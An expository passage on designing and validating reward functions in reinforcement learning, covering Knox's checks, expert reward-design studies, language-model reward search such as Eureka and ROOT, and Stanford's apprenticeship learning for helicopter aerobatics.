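If the policy is meant for a real robot, which a fall could damage, the designer would probably rank the attempts, from best to worst, as walk, drag, stand, fall. However, the fall earns more reward than standing still. Any fall after the first 3.2 seconds of walking earns more than standing for all eight seconds. The clean walk and the dragged foot earn the same reward because no quantity in the reward differs between them. Knox and colleagues call this a missing attribute.

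A penalty of 500 for falling would reduce the return of the fall to 750, which puts it below standing. The order of those two attempts is now right, but the size of the penalty also determines how much risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues calculate this with a method from utility theory. They look for the probability of success, p, at which the risky option is worth exactly as much as the safe one:

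return of standing = p × return of walking + (1 − p) × return of falling

With the penalty of 500, this becomes 1,000 = 2,500p + 750(1 − p), so p is 1/7. A policy that falls in slightly fewer than six out of seven attempts would still score higher than one that stands still. If the designer will accept at most one fall in a hundred attempts, p must be 0.99, which requires a penalty of 148,750.

The driving rewards did badly on this check too. Knox and colleagues converted each reward's break-even point into a distance driven per collision. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious would have favoured driving over staying parked even for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.)

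A penalty of 148,750 could make the robot hard to train. An untrained policy falls in nearly every attempt, so the robot may learn to stand still and never discover how to walk. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a fairly competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves. Either way, the designer still needs to know the full value, which the calculation above provides.

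Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some attempts, the program ranks the same attempts by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y those tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The four attempts in the table form six pairs. The original reward puts four of them in the same order as the designer does, reverses one and ties one, so the coefficient is 3/√30, or about 0.55. The penalty of 500 raises the coefficient to 0.91, and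 it stays below 1 because of the dragged foot.

Unlike some earlier measures, the coefficient doesn't require a known correct reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, as long as all the attempts start from the same distribution of states. In a small study in a simple grid world, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions, both with and without using the coefficient. With it, participants chose rewards that produced good policies 41 percent more often, and 82 percent of them preferred having it.

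The coefficient ignores how far apart two returns are, so penalties of 251 and 148,750 for falling score the same. The method can rank mixtures of outcomes as well as single attempts, so the designer can get round this by adding a mixture to the list, such as a policy that walks in 90 percent of attempts and falls in the rest. A more serious limit is that the list contains only behaviour someone has thought of. If nobody includes a robot rolling along the floor, a coefficient of 1 does not show whether the reward ranks rolling correctly.

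Designers therefore still need to train a policy, and they can then use another of Knox and colleagues' checks. When the trained policy does something undesirable, the designer takes the recorded attempt, changes it as little as possible to remove the fault, and compares the two returns. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole, whereas if its return is lower, the problem is more likely in the learning algorithm.

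*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also about driving, found no comprehensive method for validating rewards other than the eight checks, but warned that some of them are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

Knox and colleagues count trial and error as a warning sign. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted the formula until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designer is adjusting shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, or if watching the robot has changed the designer's idea of good behaviour. They worry about designers who change the definition of the task to suit one learning algorithm.

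### What experts do when they revise a reward

Booth and colleagues tested whether this happens. They recruited 30 people from four US research universities, including 17 doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. The others were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents. Everyone received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

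The environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid of squares and has no physics. Food is in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The intended task is to spend as few steps hungry as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

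A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have specified the task exactly, and all of the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, which ruled out poor training as a cause of failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to correct behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, so by this stricter standard 53 percent of the experts had written a reward for the wrong task.

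Most of the errors had the same cause. Participants asked how good each situation was and gave it a number to match, without considering how the numbers would add up. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, which led to these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ordering looks sensible. An agent that does so collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes to eat will eventually become thirsty and have to walk back to the water, receiving −1 per step. Of the 30 participants, 83 percent rated situations in this way at some point, and only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. The reward that made the bicycle go round in circles had a similar fault.

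Many of these rewards worked in one layout and failed in another. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a reward as reliable only in the situations its designer had in mind.

They also tested whether a reward that suits one learning set-up suits another. They used Q-learning, a simple algorithm, to train agents on 5,196 reward functions at several discount factors, then ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the real task. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. For one reward, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 raised the average time an agent spent not hungry during training from about 6 steps in 200 to about 47.

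Changing the algorithm had equally large effects. With one reward, agents trained using the DDQN algorithm stayed fed for an average of 46 steps in 200, while those trained using A2C stayed fed for practically none. Booth and colleagues had picked this case because it was extreme, so they repeated it with 30 new runs. The gap was smaller but still large, at about 28 steps for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

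They call a reward overfitted when it does well in the set-up where its designer tested it but worse than some alternative across a wider range of set-ups. In the study with people, 22 participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68 percent) had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because it ignores the algorithm each person chose, and someone who picked at random from their own attempts might fail it too. The experiments without people are stronger evidence that overfitting occurs.

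The study covers a single environment, so it is unclear how far its findings apply to robots. A walking reward with seventeen terms gives the designer many more ways to make mistakes than one with four numbers, but a fault in a robot's movement may also be easier to see. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps the algorithm learn, and judging every policy by the first. Potential-based shaping is a safe way to derive the second from the first.

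### Language models take over the loop

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write and revise rewards. The best-known early system comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, who used OpenAI's GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. The system gives the language model a short description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward.
2. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions.
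3. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policies with a separate measure of success.
4. It keeps the best candidate and summarises how the value of each reward term changed during training.
5. The model reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. For each task, they ran five searches of five rounds each, producing up to 400 candidate rewards. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. When the model was given only the success score instead of the summaries, its results on one set of nine tasks fell by an average of 28.6 percent.

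Eureka and the human experts each had advantages in the comparison. Eureka could try hundreds of rewards, and it selected among them using the same success measure that was later used to compare them with the human rewards. But the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

In one experiment, written human feedback replaced the success measure. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what was wrong, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. The resulting robot ran slightly slower than the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 people who compared the videos preferred it. Its gait was safer and more stable, which the speed score did not measure.

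Many similar systems followed, usually tested with different robots, language models and training budgets. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic built 14 published methods into one program and compared six of them under equal conditions on 21 tasks. The tasks came from four collections: standard MuJoCo robots such as the Hopper, Meta-World (a robot arm that opens drawers and presses buttons), Assistax (a robot that helps a patient) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid that walks and crawls). Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the reference reward, which is the reward function shipped with a benchmark.

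The six methods performed similarly. One of them, REvolve, which evolves several groups of candidate rewards separately, performed best in three of the four collections.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, including giving the model tips on writing rewards and keeping 16 candidates alive instead of one. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the saved version of the policy that earned the most under that reward, instead of the final version
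- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Some of the other 26 may have benefits too small to detect with nine tasks. The researchers also combined simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall, even when the ranking excluded the tasks used during development.

Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the structure of a reward. Eureka also compared writing 16 candidates at once with spreading them over several rounds. This made no difference on the seven of ten Meta-World tasks that were solved at the first attempt, but feedback mostly helped on the other three.

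The rewards did not become more like the reference rewards as they improved. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the difference shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. This is not necessarily a fault, since a robot can learn a task well from a reward that does not resemble the reference reward. But it means a search can raise the score without bringing the reward closer to an independent statement of the task.

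### High scores for unnatural movements

To find out whether high-scoring robots behaved as intended, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips from 22 tasks. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in a natural way. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

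| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the humans rated the robot more highly than the benchmark score did. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the right place, which the score did reflect.

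On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. Across the whole collection, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The correlation of 0.26 therefore needs some care in interpretation, because the ratings vary so little.

To check whether the learning algorithm was causing the strange gaits, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the best learned policies. The fault is therefore in the walking reward, because an upright posture, a forward speed close to 1 metre per second and low control effort are not enough to define walking. The two policies are concrete examples of the harmful exchanges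 that are possible under Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackability.

The most dangerous case was a robot that scratched a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but a return sums the reward over 1,000 steps, so a single dangerous moment can have little effect on it. The robot scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward intended to represent human preferences.

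The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it cannot show how people in general would judge these movements. On the few clips that both raters saw, they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). These limitations have little bearing on the main finding on HumanoidBench, since few people would call backward hopping a normal walk, but are more serious for the arm tasks, where the raters were often unsure what a natural movement would look like.

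The researchers note that a task description usually says what a robot should achieve but little about how to do it. They expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as language models get better at designing rewards, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This remains a hypothesis, since they did not compare stronger and weaker models. It is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploited some flawed rewards more, although that finding concerns more capable agents rather than a more capable reward designer.

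They also warn against letting a model be the only judge. Some methods rank rewards by having a vision model judge video frames. The model judged poor policies accurately but was least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

Some of the errors came from the material given to the judge, a vision model. It had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered, and nobody noticed until people looked at the clips and rendered them again. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions. An automated loop would have continued to optimise using the resulting scores. The researchers recommend checking systematically whether the relevant outcome is visible to a judge and whether its ratings follow the intended goal.

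### Rewards for movements described in words

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), another system from October 2026, starts from descriptions that include how the robot should move, such as "walk forward with a trot gait". In a trot, a four-legged robot moves diagonally opposite legs together. A reward for forward speed alone might produce a robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones.

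ROOT trains a new policy for each candidate reward and films it from several angles. A video model compares the film with the description and identifies what is wrong. The system stores the reward, the policy, the measurements and the criticism in a tree, where each revision branches from the reward it modifies. Before the next attempt, one language model proposes a change, a second looks for flaws in the proposal, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. Because failed attempts stay in the tree, the search can return to an older reward when a revision makes things worse.

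Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven tasks, with each method using its own search budget. They scored five of the tasks partly or wholly on when the robot's feet touched the ground. ROOT came first on three tasks and second on the other four. For trotting, ROOT scored 86.8 percent and Eureka scored 79.6 percent. For a canter, a three-beat gait, ROOT scored 70.5 percent and Eureka scored 0.8 percent. On a task where the Ant, a four-legged robot, had to crawl sideways, ROOT scored 47.7 percent and the best method scored 65.2 percent.

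The stored history seems to account for much of this. On three of the harder tasks, ROOT's average fell from 51 percent to 11 percent when it had no access to earlier attempts, and to 2 percent when it also had no video feedback. However, the three test runs per task all used the same selected policy, so they measure only how consistently that policy performs. A new search might produce a better or worse one.

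Excluding ties, human viewers preferred ROOT's movements in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the behaviour. The lower figure is close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

Three other video models rated the finished movements out of 5, and their ratings show why a designer also needs measurements. LAPP, a method that Sadikoglu and colleagues had adapted for the comparison, received 3.94 for its trot and 4.17 for its pace, a gait in which the legs on the same side move together. In the simulator's measurements, the trot scored 0 percent and the pace 7.5 percent. This score multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a failure in any one of them brings it close to zero, and the published figures do not show which one failed. Still, the video models rated these movements as mostly good, even though they were given three camera angles and data about falls.

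The measurements can also be misleading. Viewers preferred ROOT's crab-crawl to those of the other methods taken together, although its contact score, which measures the timing of contacts but not posture or style, was well below the best.

Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran the trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the policy kept the diagonal pattern and stepped more regularly than both the manufacturer's controller and one trained on a handwritten reward, though the manufacturer's controller synchronized the diagonal legs more closely.

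### What to record besides the reward

A designer revising a reward needs evidence from outside the reward, most importantly a separate measure of success written before training starts. For the Hopper's backflip, an attempt might count as a success if the torso turns a full circle backwards while the foot is off the floor, the robot lands on its foot, and it is still upright one second later. A simulator can check all three conditions. The measure can be a simple yes or no because no algorithm has to learn from it.

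Designers should leave this measure out of the reward, and preferably not use it to choose between rewards either. Eureka and most of its successors keep whichever candidate reward scores best on a success measure, so the search will favour rewards that exploit flaws in that measure, just as training favours behaviour that exploits flaws in a reward. A designer who uses such a system should reserve a second measure for the final test.

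Contact forces need a separate record of both the peak and the average, because a peak force would have injured the patient. The simulator can save the Hopper's foot contacts even though the policy does not observe them. The timing of contacts is also useful because it distinguishes hopping from sliding, and trotting from dragging the hind legs.

The record of a reward should also include its settings. Booth and colleagues' results show that a reward can succeed at one discount factor and fail at another, so the formula alone is hard to judge later. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, ending rules and time step.

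Video can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, provided the relevant details are in view. For a backflip, that means a side view with the foot and floor visible throughout. The designer should watch ordinary attempts as well as the best and worst. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method for choosing test situations likely to expose a bad reward. In tests with a simulated designer, it worked better than picking the situations that looked hardest. One situation that exposed a fault was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

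## Learning a helicopter's objective from demonstrations

People can often demonstrate a movement that they cannot write as a formula. In a series of papers from 2004 to 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and others at Stanford worked out how to use such demonstrations, mainly to teach aerobatics to a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They wrote most of the helicopter's objective themselves at first, but by the end they were deriving most of it from an expert pilot's flights.

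### A flip that a helicopter can fly

In a forward flip, the helicopter rotates 360 degrees about its left-to-right axis, ideally while staying in place. The obvious way to specify this is a target path, which lists the helicopter's intended position and angle at every moment. A designer might choose one fixed position and an angle that increases steadily from 0 to 360 degrees.

No helicopter can fly that path. The main rotor pushes only along its own axis, so nothing holds the helicopter up while it is on its side. In a fifth of a second without upward thrust, it drops 20 centimetres and reaches a falling speed of 2 metres per second. Once it is upside down, the controller has to reverse the angle of the rotor blades so that they push the helicopter upwards, and it has to regain the lost height before the flip ends. A flyable target path has to include this drop and recovery, with the right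 size and timing.

To check whether a helicopter can fly a path that looks like a flip, a designer needs an accurate model of how it flies near that path, as Abbeel and colleagues explained in 2010. No textbook model predicts this well from a helicopter's dimensions and specifications, so the team had to learn part of the model from flight data.

If the target path is impossible to fly, the weights in the reward determine how the helicopter deviates from it. Suppose that at some moment the error in position and the error in angle, in suitable units, must add up to at least 1, and that the reward subtracts a weighted sum of their squares. With equal weights, the best compromise is an error of 0.5 in each. If position has nine times the weight of angle, the best compromise is 0.1 in position and 0.9 in angle, which may no longer look like a flip. A designer with an impossible target has to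 find weights that produce a good compromise throughout the manoeuvre.

### Matching the expert's totals

The group's method for learning from an expert began with driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say they can both drive competently but doubt they could write down a reward for driving well, because it would need exact weights for following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. They propose apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task by watching an expert do it.

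A program can learn from demonstrations by copying the expert's action in each situation. But in lecture slides named after Abbeel and Ng's paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge writes that a policy is typically very complex, while the reward behind it is often fairly simple. Abbeel and Ng therefore use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward instead.

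Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each feature φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The program knows the features but not the weights. For any policy, it can add up each feature over time, with later moments counting for less, to get a list of feature totals, μ (mu). Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the return is the same weighted sum of the totals:

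return = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If the distance between their lists of totals is at most ε, their returns differ by at most ε. A program that matches the expert's totals will do about as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even if it never identifies that reward.

To match them, the program works in rounds:

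1. It starts with any policy and measures its feature totals.
2. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy so far by the largest possible margin.
3. If this margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, it stops.
4. Otherwise it trains a new policy on those weights, measures the new totals and goes back to step 2.

As an example, take a hovering helicopter with two features, closeness to its assigned spot and smoothness of the controls. For simplicity, these figures are averages over a flight instead of discounted totals:

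| Policy | Closeness | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A (the starting policy) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Policy A stays as close as the pilot but flies less smoothly, so the program starts by putting all the weight on smoothness. Training on that reward produces B, which hardly touches the controls and drifts away. The program then looks for weights that score the pilot above both A and B. The best weights count closeness twice as heavily as smoothness, giving the pilot 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 and both A and B 1.4. Training on these weights produces C, which holds its position with constant jerky corrections. The program stops here because the pilot's averages are exactly halfway between B's and C's, so no weights can score the pilot above both.

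A program that tosses a coin before each flight to choose between B and C has the same averages as the pilot. It therefore earns the same average reward as the pilot under any weights, which is all the method guarantees. But each of its flights either drifts or jerks, and none looks like the pilot's. If the pilot was trying to be fairly close and fairly smooth at the same time, a weighted sum of these two features cannot express that aim. Abbeel and Ng also let the designer inspect the policies and pick one, as they did in their own driving experiments.

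They proved that the number of rounds is limited and depends on the number of features, not on the size of the environment. The same is true of the number of demonstrations, m. For the result to be within ε of the expert with a chance of failure of at most δ (delta), it is enough that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With 15 features, an allowed error of a tenth of the highest possible return and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. This is a worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and each time the program found a policy that visibly drove in the same style. In a large grid world, the method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than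 methods that copied the expert's actions needed.

### Many rewards for one demonstration

The method matches totals instead of trying to recover the true reward because the demonstrations rarely determine that reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, as Ge notes, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy. Ng and Russell treat this ambiguity as a key issue for all three methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

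Some of these differences are harmless, but others matter when the situation changes. Suppose a pilot always hovers at 10 metres. This fits both a reward for being at exactly 10 metres and a reward for staying above 5 metres with as little movement as possible. If the helicopter starts at 20 metres, a policy trained on the first reward will descend, while one trained on the second will stay where it is.

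Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so better data of the same kind would not help. They show that, for a class of problems in which the expert's actions are partly random, watching the expert pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. A pilot can fly in wind as well as in calm air, but asking a pilot to use another discount factor seems impractical.

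Abbeel and Ng's driving results include a case where two intentions looked alike on one feature:

| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Drive off-road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
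| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collision, one on purpose and the other through indifference. The inferred weights reflect this difference, presumably because a driver who leaves the verge to hit a car gives evidence of wanting to hit it. This was a good outcome, but Abbeel and Ng make no guarantee about any particular set of weights.

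### The 2006 flights and their hand-set weights

In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues used a pilot's flights both to build the simulator and to choose the reward. For the simulator, the pilot flew for five minutes, moving each of the four controls back and forth at varying speeds. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the helicopter's accelerations from its current motion and controls. They used data only from upright flight because their sensors were much less accurate when the helicopter was upside down.

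They designed a controller in this simulator and tried it on the real helicopter. If it flew badly, they added the data from that flight to the model and designed another. This procedure never needed more than three rounds. If a controller relied on an error in the model, its flight would produce data from the conditions where the model was wrong. Standard algorithms for exploring an unknown system would have crashed the helicopter by deliberately trying unfamiliar manoeuvres, whereas this procedure tests only controllers meant to fly well.

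The reward was a sum of squared quantities, each with a negative weight, so an error of two metres cost four times as much as an error of one metre. It had 24 features, which covered:

- errors in position, angle, speed and rate of turn, measured from a target path
- the size of each control input
- the change in each input since the last step
- errors accumulated over time

Squared penalties suited the learning algorithm, differential dynamic programming, which treats the physics as linear close to the current path. With linear physics and a squared penalty, it can calculate the best controller exactly. It then works out the path this controller would fly and repeats the calculation around that path.

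The researchers recorded the pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the 24 weights, but the weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. This problem did not arise in the driving simulator, where a bad intermediate policy does no damage. The researchers do not say why the weights were unsafe, but the hovering example suggests a reason. The algorithm chooses weights that expose the differences between the expert and earlier policies, so it can pass through extremes such as B and C before it finds a good mixture.

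The researchers therefore applied the algorithm's idea by hand. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's, looked for the features that differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For the flip, they took about an hour to find weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in the simulator. On the real helicopter, the controller oscillated, which the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty on changes in the controls from one step to the next. This gave them the final controller. They used the same weights for a sideways roll.

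The penalty on changes in the controls conflicted with the task, because a flip requires some fast changes. The researchers resolved this by designing the controller in two stages. First they calculated the sequence of control inputs that would be best without any disturbances. Then they designed the actual controller and penalised only changes that were not part of the planned sequence.

The hand-written target path also caused problems. For flips and rolls, it was so far from anything the helicopter could fly that the algorithm failed to find a working controller. The researchers therefore started with an artificial model in which the helicopter followed the target path almost exactly, then gradually changed it into the realistic model.

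The most accurate flights were "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose towards the centre. In one tail-in funnel, flown at 5.3 metres per second with a radius of 5 metres, the helicopter's root mean square error over twelve circuits was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most. The result depended on a penalty for accumulated heading error, one of the less obvious features. Without it, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. A similar penalty on accumulated position error did not help, and controllers that gave it a large weight were often unstable.

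In 2010 the group described its early funnels as expert-level and its early flips and rolls as reliable but novice-level.

### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, stopped writing the target path by hand and inferred it from the pilot's attempts. The 2010 paper gives the full procedure:

1. The pilot flies for 20 minutes to provide data for a rough model of the helicopter, which serves for every manoeuvre.
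2. The pilot demonstrates the manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep roughly five good attempts.
3. A program infers the path that the pilot was trying to fly.
4. The program uses the same demonstrations to build a more accurate model of the helicopter along that path.
5. The researchers choose a reward that penalises departures from the path, and an algorithm computes a controller.
6. The helicopter flies the manoeuvre. If the flight isn't good enough, its data go into the model and the algorithm computes a new controller.

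The third step is necessary because even an expert rarely flies a perfect flip. Different attempts have different faults, so together they reveal more about the intended flip than any one does, but simply averaging them doesn't work, because the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. Suppose the pilot performs two identical one-second flips, starting the second half a second later in the recording. Their average lasts a second and a half and turns at half speed through the first and last quarters of the flip. The helicopter would spend twice as long as in either original flip turning between upright and its side, with little to hold it up.

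Coates and colleagues treat the intended path as hidden, and each demonstration as a distorted recording of it:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + random error

The matching moment allows for differences in timing. The hidden path has twice as many time steps as an average demonstration, and each step of a demonstration advances one, two or three steps along it. A demonstration can therefore run at anything from half to one and a half times the normal pace, and its pace can change during the manoeuvre. Drift accounts for the slow, unintended movement of a helicopter that the pilot is trying to keep in one place.

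The program alternates between two calculations. It first finds the timing that best aligns each demonstration with its current estimate of the hidden path, using a method that speech-recognition researchers developed to align words spoken at different speeds. It then uses this timing to re-estimate the hidden path with a smoothing method that weighs the demonstrations against the model of the helicopter's dynamics. This keeps the estimate close to a path the helicopter can fly.

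The rough model alone would not be good enough for this. In the first 40 seconds of an aerobatic display, its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by about one to two times the acceleration due to gravity. But the errors recurred at the same points in every demonstration, so once the program had aligned the recordings, it could estimate the errors and correct the model.

The researchers could also add the kind of advice an instructor gives a beginner. They told the program that the helicopter should stay in place during flips and rolls, and that the path of a loop should lie in a single vertical plane. The program treats this advice as another noisy observation and allows some deviation from it, since a helicopter cannot flip perfectly on the spot. The advice is a small handwritten part of the objective, and it supplies something the pilot intended but none of the demonstrations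 showed.

### Less need to tune the weights

Someone still has to choose the weights in the fifth step, but this was much easier than before. Abbeel and colleagues reported in 2010 that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, probably because the inferred path, unlike many of the paths they had specified by hand, was very close to one the helicopter could fly.

The earlier example of two errors shows why. When the errors in position and angle had to add up to at least 1, the weights determined how large each one was. If the target is flyable, both errors can be zero, which is the best result under any positive weights. The reward that Coates and colleagues used also penalised departures from the inferred control inputs and from their planned rate of change, but a helicopter flying the path exactly as intended would have incurred neither penalty. In practice, wind and model errors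 still push the helicopter off the path, and the weights then affect how it returns.

The demonstrations in effect moved the difficult part of the objective from the weights to the path. The helicopter now flew its rolls with a spread in position of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres under the 2006 controller, and used less thrust. Its flips improved in the same ways. The group had failed every time it tried to write a path by hand for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The helicopter flew the inferred path at the first attempt.

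The helicopter also flew complete displays of about a dozen manoeuvres in quick succession. Its typical position error was 3.29 metres in the first display and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from its own flights to the model. The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than the demonstrations it had learned from.

The comparison with 2006 doesn't isolate the effect of the inferred path, because the new controllers also had a more accurate model of the helicopter and recalculated their plan 20 times a second during the flight, each time covering the next two seconds. The recalculation mattered in strong wind, which once pushed the helicopter so far off course during a tic-toc that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. The tic-toc is better evidence for the inferred path, since the researchers say the difficulty was creating a feasible path by hand.

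The group also edited demonstrations. To land with the engine off, a helicopter glides down, slows just above the ground and settles using the energy left in its spinning rotor. For the slowing phase, the researchers took the pilot's best attempt and slowed it down so that it ended with no horizontal speed. The helicopter made 25 such landings without damage. For "chaos", in which the helicopter flips continuously while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis, they used demonstrations of ordinary flips, so the pilot did not have to demonstrate chaos itself. They removed the spin from the reward and the model, and had a separate part of the controller turn the helicopter at 320 degrees per second.

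### From helicopters to humanoid acrobatics

Much of today's humanoid acrobatics relies on the same kind of objective, with a recorded human movement as the target path. An influential early version comes from Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, who trained simulated characters to imitate short clips of motion capture. At each step, the character earns

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speeds + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

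Each of the four terms is 1 when the character matches the clip exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For example, the hands-and-feet term is exp(−40 × the sum of the squared distances in metres). Suppose two joints are each off by 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the hands, feet and centre of mass are each off by 10 centimetres, and the joint speeds are right. The pose term is then 0.70, the hands-and-feet term is 0.20, and the reward for the step is about 0.67.

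The weights stayed the same for every clip. Training on a 1.75-second backflip clip took 72 million steps, about four weeks of simulated time. The final policy earned 0.729 of the maximum possible reward, compared with 0.985 for walking and 0.485 for a front flip. Unlike OpenAI's backflip formula, the clip includes the landing, so the character earns reward for it without anyone having to describe a good landing.

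The reward alone was often not enough to teach the most difficult movements. A character that always starts on its feet has to learn a well-coordinated jump before it can earn reward for turning over in the air, and until it can land, jumping scores worse than not jumping. Peng and colleagues therefore used the clip as a source of useful starting positions as well as a target. They started attempts at random points in it, including the middle of the flip, much as Popov and colleagues had started their robot arm partway through stacking a brick. They also ended an attempt when the character's head or torso hit the ground.

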